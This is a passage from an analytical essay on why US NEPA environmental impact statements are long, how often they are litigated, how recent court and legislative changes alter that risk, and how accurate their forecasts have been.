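The model has a single writer, but many people work on a real statement, and they want different things from it. Stern and Mortimer asked all 25 interviewees how they would recognise a successful NEPA process. Eighteen said it was one where the project goes ahead, 13 mentioned effective public involvement, and 7 said that nobody sues. Only 4 mentioned a good final decision, and 2 mentioned high-quality science. Stern and Mortimer thought the more likely explanation was that the procedure was becoming an end in itself, though a good decision may have seemed too obvious to mention.

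*The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2010), a later study of the Forest Service, found that the answer depends on a person's job. The team members who do most of the daily work put more weight than their colleagues on avoiding lawsuits and appeals. They also put more weight on limiting environmental harm and satisfying the various groups involved, so their defensive writing shouldn't be mistaken for indifference to the forest. The line officers, who usually make the decision, cared most about getting the project done efficiently and least about limiting harm. Advisory staff cared most about disclosing the analysis properly.

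A companion paper by Stern, Predmore and colleagues (2010), *From the office to the field*, calls NEPA a "playing field for competing accountabilities", where officers, specialists and advisers each try to influence the result. This probably lengthens the documents too, because a specialist can insist on another section about her own field, a lawyer can insist on one about last year's court case, and whoever cuts a section takes the blame if a judge later asks for it.

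### The Council's 1997 diagnosis

In the letter that opens the Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 review of NEPA's first 25 years, the Council's chair, Kathleen McGinty, writes that agencies sometimes consult others only after they have effectively made the decision. Other agencies and the public then feel ignored and may oppose even a worthy project. The agency may respond by trying to make its document "litigation-proof", which adds cost and time "but not necessarily quality". McGinty also writes that some agencies treat the statement as "an end in itself".

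The Council on Environmental Quality called the law a success overall, and the letter doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. The letter's explanation is useful because it shows that p depends partly on what the agency does. An agency that listens early may face fewer people who want to sue, and so have less need to cover the forty topics.

Some of Stern and Mortimer's interviewees had seen this succeed, and spoke well of informal meetings and site visits early in a project. A Forest Service employee said that some people who would have appealed against a timber sale after reading the document did not appeal after walking through the site. Other interviewees thought the groups most likely to sue would oppose the project whatever anyone told them. If so, listening early lowers the risk of a challenge from ordinary neighbours, but the most capable opponents can still search the statement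 for gaps.

### Consultants and templates

Agencies often pay outside firms to do some of the writing. The Corps sometimes has a contractor write the entire EIS. The other agencies in Stern and Mortimer's study more often used contractors for a single piece of analysis, for editing, or to check that a document met every NEPA requirement. A consulting firm has even less reason than the agency to care about v, since it won't have to live with the project, but it may lose a client if a judge finds a flaw in its work. One interviewee had been unhappy with a couple of contractors, and "it turned out they were in part getting paid on volume", though this one remark doesn't show that such contracts are common. Contractors can also make a document easier to read, as when the Forest Service hired one to turn "scientific gobbledygook" into ordinary language.

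Templates lower c, the cost of covering a topic. Most of the interviewees reused the layout or text of earlier statements, usually because they couldn't finish on time otherwise. If a template cuts c from $50,000 to $5,000 and a remand still costs $20 million, the defensive writer will include any topic whose absence adds more than 0.025 percentage points to the risk of a remand, a tenth of the earlier threshold. It then makes sense to keep almost any topic that a plaintiff has ever raised. Removing a topic may cost more than leaving it in, because the agency has to find someone who will say that it is safe to remove.

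Templates can also make a document longer when nobody is thinking about judges. On one Park Service project, different experts wrote separate sections, and sometimes separate paragraphs of the same section, to fit a pattern taken from earlier statements. A contractor then combined them into a document with 493 pages and more than 200 pages of appendices. It was very repetitive, and the team leader thought readers would struggle to find their way around it.

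Many staff felt guilty about working this way, and some team leaders did not want their regional NEPA coordinators to know. The coordinators disagreed about it. One suspected that cutting and pasting was the common factor in the agency's faulty documents, while another thought a standard fill-in-the-blank form would make the process less confusing.

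## How much of the length does litigation explain?

Forest Service staff worry a great deal about lawsuits, which are rare, though researchers disagree about how rare. By one estimate, opponents sue over about one NEPA decision in 450. By another, they sue over more than a quarter of large transport and energy projects, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. Both estimates can be right, because the first is a share of NEPA decisions and the second is a share of large projects.

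### One decision in 450, or one project in four

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, based the low figure on CEQ reports for 2001 to 2013. Opponents filed 1,499 NEPA suits in those years, about 115 a year. (The article's tables show that these are cases filed, although its abstract calls them court opinions.) Nobody counts all NEPA decisions, so Ruple and Race estimated the total. Agencies published an average of 513 draft and final EISs a year, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had estimated that EISs were less than 1% of all reviews. Ruple and Race treated them as exactly 1%, which gives about 51,300 reviews a year and roughly one suit for every 450 reviews.

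The true rate is probably lower. Law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, who published a study of environmental litigation in 2018, put the total at about 145,000 reviews a year for 2008 to 2015. At 115 suits a year, that would be about one suit for every 1,260 reviews. The Congressional Research Service gives similar round numbers of 100 to 150 cases a year and more than 100,000 actions.

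This 0.2% rate isn't much use to someone writing an EIS, because around 95% of the decisions behind it are categorical exclusions, many of them for things nobody would sue over. Ruple and Race's data can be used to estimate an upper limit for EISs alone. Agencies finished about 241 final EISs a year, so if each of the 115 suits had challenged a different one, opponents would have sued over 48% of them. The real share must be well below that, because some suits concern EAs or exclusions and some EISs attract several suits.

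Bennon and Wilson studied a much smaller group, the 355 large transport and energy projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018. They found lawsuits against 28% of them, and 89% of those lawsuits included a NEPA claim, so about a quarter of the projects faced a NEPA claim. The lawsuit rate was 31% for transmission lines, 38% for wind farms, 50% for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar plants, though the solar figure covers only plants big enough to need an EIS.

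| Study | What it covers | Period | How often opponents sued | Outcomes and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions, with an estimated total | 2001–2013 | About 1 in 450 | The government won slightly more often than in other civil suits against it |
| Adelman and Glicksman | Published and unpublished court cases | 2001–2015 | Between 0.3 and 1.8 times an agency's share of all EISs | Environmental plaintiffs won 35% of cases in district court and 27% on appeal; the median case took 23 months |
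| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large transport and energy projects with an EIS | 2010–2018 | 28% | Fewer than half of all the projects, sued or not, were operating when the study ended |

A sample of appeals would give a different picture again, because it leaves out every suit that ended in a district court and so will tend to contain the longest lawsuits. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) cites a 2024 review of appellate cases by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting.

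Combining the studies gives a crude estimate of the risk that different writers face. If a quarter of large infrastructure projects face a NEPA claim and plaintiffs win 35% of the time, the chance of losing a NEPA case is about 9%. For the average federal decision, it is under 0.1%. These figures are rough because the calculation applies a win rate from one sample to another. Still, a Bureau of Land Management official reviewing a solar plant has good reason to expect a lawsuit, while a colleague approving a routine office lease does not.

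A lawsuit can hold up a project even if the government wins. Adelman and Glicksman found that the median case the government won took 18 months. An approval normally stays in force while a suit is pending, but lenders may not want to finance a project that a court could still cancel.

### What a low rate can tell us

Ruple and Race conclude that critics may be overstating the burden of NEPA litigation. Their conclusion holds up fairly well for the number of lawsuits. Filings fell from 138 in 2001 to 96 in 2013, or 30%, while the number of final EISs fell by 16%. Filings peaked at 166 in 2004, so the size of the drop depends a little on the years chosen. NEPA cases still made up about 12% of all environmental and land suits against the government, which is a lot for a single law.

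The number of lawsuits is much weaker evidence about the length of documents. In the earlier model, a small risk was enough to make writers add pages, and if those pages prevent a lawsuit, the document never appears in the litigation data. A low rate of lawsuits could therefore mean that agencies have little to fear, that they have spent decades writing documents that are hard to attack, or that most of the documents are good. Some plaintiffs are clearly selective, since environmental groups won 35% of their district court cases while other NEPA plaintiffs won 16%. Ruple and Race reasonably infer that these groups save their money for strong cases. If so, careful documents do discourage lawsuits, and some of the pages that look defensive help prevent them.

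Ruple and Race compared how long eight agencies took to complete their EISs with how often opponents sued each agency, relative to the number of EISs it produced. The slower agencies seemed to attract fewer suits. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years and faced 0.3 times its expected share of EIS litigation, while the Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years and faced 1.4 times its share. Ruple and Race warn that hurrying an EIS may invite a lawsuit.

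There is very little evidence that spending longer on impact statements protects agencies from lawsuits. Ruple and Race report in a footnote that the relationship is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), which they attribute to the small number of agencies. Using the median times in their table, the correlation is about −0.45, but only about −0.09 without the Federal Highway Administration. One agency therefore accounts for nearly all of the pattern, and highways differ from forests in many ways besides the time spent on paperwork. The Fish and Wildlife Service was slower than most but faced 1.8 times its expected share of suits, the highest ratio of the eight agencies, while the Department of Energy was quick and faced fewer suits than expected.

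Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause. A slow review may give an agency time to find its mistakes and settle with its neighbours, or slow agencies may happen to build things that few national groups oppose. An agency that expects a lawsuit may also take longer over its EIS, which would hide some of the benefit of taking care. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar projects within one agency.

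Ruple and Race also argue that litigation could cancel out the time saved in preparation, given the 23-month median. This is true for a project that is challenged in court. But suppose an agency saves a year on every EIS and each additional lawsuit stops a project for the full 23 months. The agency would lose time overall only if faster reviews raised the chance of a suit by more than about 52 percentage points, and there is no evidence in the data of an effect that large.

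The same litigation ratios can be set beside CEQ's page counts for the five agencies that appear in both sources.

| Agency | Median pages in final EISs, 2013–2018 | Median years to prepare | Share of EIS suits divided by share of EISs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Highway Administration | 437 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 544 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 840 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
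| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 479 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Forest Service | 365 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

If the risk of a lawsuit explained most of the difference in length between agencies, the Forest Service should write the longest statements of the five, but it writes the shortest. This counts against that explanation, although five agencies are too few to prove anything, and a timber sale probably needs fewer pages than a motorway through a city. The table also can't show the effect of a fear of lawsuits that all five agencies share. If every agency adds 200 pages in case a judge reviews the statement, those pages won't contribute to the differences between agencies.

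### Other reasons for long and slow reviews

Ruple and Race list several things other than litigation that can slow a review. An agency may lack money or staff, or may have to wait for surveys. The company behind the project may change its plans halfway through, or a new administration may have new priorities. They cite Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, where politics and scientific uncertainty contributed more to decades of delay than NEPA did. Cases like this raise the average review time.

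Bennon and Wilson's results also suggest that lawsuits are not the main cause of delay. Transport projects, which rely more on public money, had fewer suits than energy projects but longer reviews. The energy sectors with more private money got through review faster, even though opponents sued more often and sponsors cancelled more projects. A larger share of their projects were still completed. A private developer paying interest has a strong reason to hurry, while a state highway department waiting for its next budget may have much less reason to, in which case a faster EIS might go unused until the money arrived.

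Of the rival explanations, other laws bear most on length. Bennon and Wilson describe NEPA as an "umbrella" over permits required by the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and others, and agencies often put much of the analysis for these permits into the EIS. An EIS may have 200 pages on fish because of the Endangered Species Act, and abolishing NEPA wouldn't remove the need for that work. The overlap also affects the litigation figures, since opponents often sue under several laws at once. Ruple and Race cite a study of Forest Service cases from 1989 to 2008, which found that the agency won on NEPA but lost under another law in 7.5% of cases. That share is small, but it covers only one agency and excludes cases where NEPA was one of several claims that succeeded.

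Project complexity also affects length, and it is hard to separate from the risk of a lawsuit. A pipeline across four states crosses more rivers than a short one, so its statement has more to cover, and it also passes more people who may object. A researcher who found that long statements attract more lawsuits, or fewer, would have to account for complexity before drawing any conclusion about cause.

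This is consistent with agency staff's accounts of writing defensive pages, but it means we can't calculate from a litigation rate how many pages litigation accounts for. The best evidence would come from a sudden change in legal risk that didn't change the projects themselves. The United States has now had two such changes in 19 months.

### The Supreme Court's explanation

The first came from a plan by a group of Utah counties to build 88 miles of track connecting the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, wrote a 3,600-page EIS and approved the line in 2021. Eagle County in Colorado, which is on the oil trains' planned route, sued along with several environmental groups. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Board, in part because it had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling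 the railway would encourage or the effects of refining the oil elsewhere.

The Board's thousands of pages on other topics did not protect it, which fits Bennon and Wilson's account of omissions as the weak point of an EIS. The Board had mentioned both effects but declined to analyse them in detail, saying it could neither control nor regulate the drilling and refining.

The Supreme Court reversed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, as long as those choices fall within a broad range of reasonableness. An agency also need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. According to the Congressional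 Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the ruling widens agencies' discretion over their analyses and narrows the courts' review of them.

Kavanaugh also wrote that some lower courts had reviewed impact statements too aggressively, which had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer documents. Stern and Mortimer's interviewees described the same mechanism. But the opinion contains no estimate of how many pages it accounts for, and a court's statement that it happens isn't independent evidence.

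Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the Board should win but thought the majority had relied too much on policy. She would have ruled on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal power to reject a railway because of what customers might do with the oil it carried, so studying those effects couldn't have changed its decision. On her reasoning, an agency that has the power to act on a distant effect might still have to study it, while the majority's approach gives such an agency more room to decline.

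Not all supporters of the ruling dispute her description. An article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, also called *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), welcomes the result and lists the economic drag of an "over-inflated" NEPA among the leading reasons for rejecting the lower courts' approach. *Price of Speed*, a critical commentary, describes the decision as one part of a coordinated retreat from NEPA in 2025 by the Court, the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress. It accepts that the country needs more energy and housing, but objects that weaker safeguards don't guarantee that the public will get either.

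There is little evidence yet of how the ruling has affected the documents. The official page counts stop at 2018, and most statements finished since May 2025 were probably well under way before the ruling. One 2026 court decision is consistent with a softer approach. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had found that the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management failed to take a hard look at the effects of an offshore lease sale, but it sent the matter back to the bureau without cancelling the sale. The bureau had meanwhile written an additional EIS to cover what the court said was missing, so the lawsuit did add pages. Courts could already leave approvals in place before 2025, and we can't tell from one case how often they do so now.

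### The law of December 2026

The second change is much bigger. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, under which a court that found a NEPA violation could only send the analysis back to be corrected within 180 days, while the project went ahead. IFP, which published *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, liked the simplicity of this but pointed out that the remedy would be the same for a technical slip as for a complete failure of analysis.

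A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, kept much of that idea. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) notes that support had fallen from an earlier 70–27 vote, as concerns about tribal consultation remained unresolved. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, according to KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), and President Trump signed it two days later.

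Until then, a project's opponents could hope that winning under NEPA would cancel the approval. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) describes cancellation, or vacatur, as the "ordinary" remedy when an agency breaks the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the new Act, a court can generally only send a flawed review back to the agency (Beveridge & Diamond, *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform*, 2026). The agency then has up to 180 days to fix it, and the approval stays in force. A judge can still halt a project temporarily, but only if the project probably violates a federal law other than NEPA or the historic preservation law.

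The Act also makes it harder to bring a case:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they used to have up to six years.
- They must usually go straight to a federal appeals court.
- If the agency invited comments, they must have raised the issue in a detailed one, and they must show direct harm.
- Judges must defer substantially to the agency on the scope and contents of the document, which writes *Seven County* into the statute.

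The 150-day filing deadline may matter less than it sounds. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer and a fierce critic of the bill, concedes in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that this is plenty of time for anyone who has followed a project, and that plaintiffs file as fast as they can anyway. But Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) calls the loss of vacatur more important than the new limits on injunctions, because courts already rarely blocked projects on NEPA grounds alone.

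In the earlier model, the Act lowers the cost of losing a lawsuit. Suppose a remand used to cost an agency $20 million, mostly from delay, and now costs $1 million in extra work. It would then be worth spending $50,000 to cover a useless topic only if omitting it raised the risk of a remand by at least five percentage points, twenty times the old threshold. Very few topics would meet that threshold, so if fear of NEPA lawsuits makes these documents long, they should start to get shorter.

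Impact statements might shrink too far. In *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, written while the bill was before the Senate, Bookbinder imagines a two-page EIS declaring that a new coal plant in a poor neighbourhood will have no significant effects. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother to sue, since a judge could only order more work on the EIS while construction continued. He also objects to a provision in that version of the bill that would let agencies disregard research published after they announce a review. Since a full EIS can take years, an agency could ignore several years of new science.

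Bookbinder's example is extreme, and the agency would still face other laws. But his argument is a problem for anyone who blames defensive writing on the courts. The threat of losing in court made agencies include useless topics, but it also made some of them investigate questions they would rather have avoided. Once the threat is gone, an agency will still study the tortoises if it wants to know about them, but otherwise it has lost its main reason to do so.

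Others expect less to change. C2ES Action, an advocacy group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to answer objections from 17 state attorneys general. In the memorandum that C2ES Action (2026) sent to Congress, the lawyers conclude that NEPA will probably survive as a meaningful part of "the analysis agencies prepare to defend those authorizations". They meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that defensive writing will outlast the rule that supposedly caused it, because an agency will still need a thick record when someone sues under the Endangered Species Act or public land laws. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expects opponents to shift to those claims, under which a court can still stop a project.

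The rule on comments could even make some statements longer. A group that wants to keep the option of suing must now explain each objection to the agency in detail, and the agency will want to answer it. Comments and replies already lengthen many final statements, and the new rule gives opponents a reason to comment more and earlier.

It should eventually be possible to find out who is right. Opponents have often sued over large solar plants and pipelines, but much less often over highways. If fear of NEPA lawsuits explains much of the length, statements for solar plants and pipelines should shrink more than those for highways, counting words in both the body and the appendices. The comparison will be imperfect because the Act also shortens deadlines and exempts some projects from review, and agencies are still adjusting to the 2023 page limits and their own new procedures. There will also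 be few statements to compare before about 2029, because most of those due sooner were begun under the old rules.

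## Do the statements predict impacts and change decisions?

Shortening an impact statement does little harm if its forecasts were wrong or if nobody acted on them. Researchers have checked forecasts by comparing them with the results of finished projects. It is harder to find out whether the statements changed decisions, and researchers who have tried have counted very different things as influence.

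### What became of 239 forecasts

Paul Culhane, H. Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher carried out the main American audit in the 1980s and published it as a book, *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (1987). Culhane also reported the results in a volume of conference papers, Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). The researchers picked 29 statements from a random sample of 150 filed between 1974 and 1978. All 29 were for projects that had gone ahead, including dams, highways, nuclear plants, housing developments and a plan for Grand Teton National Park.

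The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, which the researchers defined as any passage about a project's future consequences. They checked 239 of these, using existing records and 120 interviews with people who knew the projects. They found usable figures for 126. They could check another 44 with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agency had carried out a promised protective measure. They judged the other 69 from interviews and documents. Biological effects were the hardest to check, with usable figures for only nine forecasts.

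Culhane sorted the results into 17 categories and then ranked these in four groups:

| Result | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, or arguably so | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, but mostly too vague or too obvious to fail | 85 | 36% |
| Partly wrong or doubtful, for example an effect noticeably larger or smaller than forecast | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harmful effect that the statement missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

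Culhane concluded that the forecasts were "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were right in a way that would have helped someone compare two options. If we exclude the 85 forecasts in the second row, most of which could hardly have been wrong, 69 of the remaining 154 were accurate (45%).

Agencies' predictions were most accurate about things the agencies controlled. Of 35 promises to limit harm, 22 closely matched what the agency then did. Forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate, and none was rated "close", the top rating. This weakness is more serious than the overall average suggests, because an official choosing between options most needs good forecasts of the disputed impacts.

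The interviews revealed only three impacts that the statements had not predicted, and two of those were minor and beneficial. The third was in Tacoma Harbour, where dredging stirred up toxic material in the sediment. The statements understated another five impacts so much that the researchers didn't count them as properly anticipated. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these five in its comments, and the Army Corps of Engineers had flatly denied it. This small number of surprises is reassuring, but the interviews could only reveal impacts that somebody had noticed, so they would have missed a slow decline in a fish that nobody was counting.

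### A good forecast and a bad one in the same statement

In 1974 the Corps proposed to blast rock out of a shipping channel on the Weymouth-Fore and Town rivers, in the Port of Boston. Petroleum tanks stood on the nearby shore, so the Corps promised that no blast would shake the closest building at more than 0.5 inches per second, a stricter limit than usual. It hired a consultant to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings went above 0.23, and one of them reached 0.53. The consultant had also recorded 0.52 when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the same house.

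The same statement said that the deeper channel would let larger tankers use the harbour. The economic case for the project depended on this, because the Corps assumed that the same tonnage would arrive on fewer, deeper ships. But after the work finished in 1977, the number of ships drawing 30 feet or more fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, and the number of shallow tankers rose. The main customer for the deep tankers, a power station with its own wharf, closed at about the time the channel was ready.

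The Corps could keep the blasting within its limit by using smaller charges, but it couldn't control whether a power company kept burning oil. The statement helped protect the tanks, or at least recorded a promise that the Corps kept, but an official who relied on it would still have paid for a channel that the expected ships didn't use.

### Why so many forecasts can't be tested

Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained numbers. Another 11% predicted no impact, and almost two-thirds were purely verbal. More than half gave no unit of measurement. Only one forecast had a numerical probability, and for most of the others a reader had to infer the likelihood from words such as "will" and "could". About a quarter included an explicit judgment of how significant the effect would be, and that judgment was seven times more likely to be "insignificant" than "significant".

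The statement on Shepard Park, a group of apartment buildings in St. Paul, Minnesota, shows how a forecast can be safe from error. It said that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the additional pupils, since enrolment was falling. The local school had about 300 pupils, down from almost 600 at the start of the decade. The forecast would therefore have been right if the new buildings had sent the school no children, and also right if they had sent 300. (The first buildings held luxury apartments and homes for older people, so there were few children to send.)

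A definite forecast can be publicly proved wrong. The 1977 statement on Newington Forest, a housing development next to a firing range in Virginia, said there was "no possibility" of projectiles overshooting the range. In April 1983, a few dozen stray bullets fired by military police hit the houses and yards.

Peter Duinker argued in the same Environment Canada volume that a wrong quantitative forecast is better than an untestable qualitative one. Culhane disagreed, writing that Congress didn't require these documents to produce data for researchers, and that the remark about the school was sensible by any ordinary standard. He is right about the school, because a planner only needs to know whether there is room. But his argument doesn't apply to every vague forecast. An official choosing between two dams can't tell which to build if the forecast for each is that it "could adversely affect"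 the same fish.

Writers are sometimes vague because they don't know the answer, and probably sometimes to protect themselves. EIANZ, the professional body for impact assessors in Australia and New Zealand, says in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that reports still tend to leave out how uncertain their predictions are, partly because practitioners want to appear confident and "avoid challenge". It adds that statements about impacts are often too ambiguous to verify, which means a report can sound confident while committing its authors to very little.

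### Later audits

*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) included only predictions that were quantified, important and testable, so vague wording couldn't inflate the measured accuracy. *Who's assessing the assessments*, a trade-press article in Canadian Consulting Engineer that cites the work second-hand, reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements. The predictions he could test were 44% accurate on average, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

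That 44% is an average score, not the share of predictions that came true. If each score is the smaller of the predicted and actual values as a percentage of the larger, a statement that predicted 44 tonnes of sediment when the actual amount was 100 tonnes would score 44%. Forecasts like that are wrong by a factor of more than two, but they might still rank two options correctly.

The predictions Buckley studied were less accurate where the harm was greater than expected, averaging 33% in those cases and 53% in the rest. He reports the difference as statistically significant, but it is borderline, since the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that the actual impact exceeded the forecast in roughly 45% of cases. If forecasters had been deliberately playing down the damage, this should have happened more often, so ordinary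 error seems a better explanation than bias for most of the misses.

A British audit reached a more favourable result. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions for 28 projects that had received planning permission. The auditors could check 488 predictions and rated 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six unpredicted impacts. They couldn't check the other 377 predictions, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on time. Of all 865 predictions, 44% were accurate or nearly accurate, 12% were inaccurate and 44% couldn't be checked.

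The 79% and Buckley's 44% are compatible because the British auditors counted "nearly accurate" as a pass and included predictions without numbers, while Buckley scored how far each predicted number was from the actual result. Many predictions that seem roughly right could score badly on his scale.

Impact statements seem to describe a place better than they forecast a project's effects on it. *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* compared the statement for Olympic Dam, a large Australian mine, with ten years of later wildlife monitoring. The statement had confirmed or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there, though it did less well on mammals. The brief field survey done for the statement was of little value, but the review of existing literature was essential. These findings cover which species live at the site, not how many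 of them would survive the mine.

### An agency that doesn't check its forecasts learns little from them

The American audit is about forty years old and covered 29 projects, although agencies filed more than 10,000 statements in the Act's first decade. Nobody seems to have repeated it on a similar scale. In AASHTO's research proposal *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, now marked as archived, state highway officials wrote that there was "limited or no information" on how accurate NEPA's predictions were. They estimated that the study would cost between $100,000 and $249,000, while another paper in the Environment Canada volume reports that in the 1980s the studies for a single short power line sometimes cost more than $500,000.

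NEPA requires an agency to predict a project's impacts but says little about what the agency should do after construction begins. Boling notes that the Council on Environmental Quality's review of the law's first 25 years found no effective way to confirm that an agency's analysis was right or that its protective measures had worked. The Council was still drafting guidance on this in 2010, when the law was 40 years old.

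Suppose a biologist predicts that a new road will kill five tortoises a year, and it kills fifteen. If nobody counts the dead tortoises, the biologist will use the same method for the next road, and colleagues who copy the text will copy the error. Weather forecasters improve partly because they find out the next day whether it rained, but someone may write impact statements for thirty years without learning how a single forecast turned out. Without those counts, the agency also can't tell which of its consultants forecast well, so it has no reason to prefer the better ones.

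Predictions often go untested outside the United States too. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, wrote that scientists assessing effects on aquatic life usually have to predict them without ever checking the predictions against what happens after development. In work on ecological assessment quoted by *Canadian Consulting Engineer*, Joanne Treweek wrote that the lack of monitoring had "greatly hampered the development of predictive methods".

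Culhane drew a similar lesson from his search for data. The records were worst for physical and biological effects, the ones NEPA was supposed to reduce. Better records exist where someone has a reason to keep them. At Paint Creek Dam in Ohio, the Corps had forecast that the reservoir's deep water would lose its oxygen in summer. It then measured temperature and oxygen at many depths, about once a month for years, and the forecast was close.

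### The critics' case that nothing changes

An accurate forecast can still have no effect on what an agency does. Several observers of NEPA's first years thought this was the normal outcome.

Joseph Sax, a law professor who had helped found modern environmental law, wrote in 1973 that faith in procedural reform was "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". He argued that hired experts don't undermine their employers, and that agencies don't abandon the industries and politicians they have always worked with. Requiring an agency to explain itself in writing doesn't change these incentives, so Sax expected the agency to do what it already wanted and then explain it.

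In a 1976 editorial in *Science*, the ecologist David Schindler complained that money for impact studies went to whoever would produce results on demand, and that the studies usually yielded large, diffuse reports full of data that nobody had interpreted. A year later, Eugene Bardach and Lucian Pugliaresi described the Interior Department's statements much as later interviewees described the defensive ones they complained about, and argued that officials had little use for them. In 1978, also in *Science*, Sally Fairfax went further and called NEPA a disaster for the environmental movement, because it had drawn environmental groups into fighting over documents when they might have won more influence over agencies by other means.

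These arguments rest on experience rather than measurement, and they date from a period when agencies were still learning what the law required. Later, calmer assessments agree with part of them. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, reviewed the practice internationally and concluded that assessments had had "far less influence" than their original supporters had hoped. In 2002 the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen objected that NEPA requires agencies to make one enormous prediction before a decision but not to check it afterwards. He also argued that the law can improve projects that never get a full EIS, because the cost of preparing one gives agencies a reason to reduce a project's harm until it no longer needs one.

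Governments commissioned studies and ignored them long before 1970. In the Environment Canada volume, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel, two Montana officials, describe the Pacific Railroad Surveys. In 1853 Congress ordered a study of every practicable rail route to the Pacific. Jefferson Davis, the Secretary of War and later president of the Confederacy, concluded in favour of the southernmost route, which would have benefited the southern states. After more than a decade of argument, the government approved a route that wasn't among the alternatives studied. Nobody involved had to answer public comments or worry about a judge, and some of NEPA's defenders think the Act made a difference by changing that.

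### Taylor's answer

Serge Taylor, a political scientist, studied the Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service for his book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). To comply with NEPA, both agencies had to employ biologists and other specialists who had previously had little say. Engineers could overrule these specialists, but Taylor argued that outside lawsuits gave the specialists more influence. A biologist could now warn that a court might stop a dam if the agency ignored the fish, and even an engineer who didn't care about fish had to take the warning seriously.

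The outside groups would have had little solid information to use in court without specialists inside the agency who understood the damage, and they gave those specialists leverage they would otherwise have lacked. Taylor therefore measured influence by directly studying the bargaining inside the agency, much of which would leave no trace in a published statement.

This argument accepts Sax's premise that agencies follow their incentives, but claims that NEPA changed those incentives. If Taylor was right, agencies should overrule their specialists more often under the Act of December 2026, unless they have changed so much since the 1970s that they no longer need pressure to listen to them.

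The statements may have changed the agencies themselves. Boling, a lawyer at the Council on Environmental Quality, writes that agencies which once gave the environment no thought now have their own environmental programmes and goals, and that for some of them the NEPA process and the formal decision are "synonymous". A lawyer in that job might be expected to say this, but it fits the later survey of the Forest Service, in which the people who did the daily analysis cared more about limiting harm than the deciding officials did.

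In their 1976 article *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, Friesema and Culhane put more weight on the outsiders. On that view, the main benefit of a statement is that other agencies and the public can see the plan and object to it. The quality of the forecasts matters less, since a neighbour can learn from even a poor one that someone intends to build a dam. Culhane still held this view after his audit. He thought NEPA had opened agencies to "some searching public and interagency scrutiny", and that this had very little to do with how many numbers the documents contained.

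### Counting the changes

More recent researchers have tried to count decisions that changed. John Ruple and Mark Capone compared the effects that statements predicted for earlier and later versions of oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. The predicted harm generally fell as the projects went through review. This is a direct way to measure influence, but it relies on forecasts. If a statement predicts that moving some wells will save 200 acres of habitat, the comparison records a saving of 200 acres whether or not the animals ever use that land. The weakness of the forecasts therefore also weakens the evidence on decisions.

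Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, instead looked for changes that agencies themselves attributed to public comments, in 108 EIS processes spanning 22 years. They report that comments led to a substantive change in the decision in 62% of cases. Agencies altered the alternatives in 78 of the 108 cases and credited the public in 69 of those 78. They altered their plans for limiting harm in 45 cases and credited the public in all of them. Comments led to a new preferred alternative less often, but the abstract is inconsistent about how often. It gives the rate as 11% and the count as 21 of 104, which is 20%.

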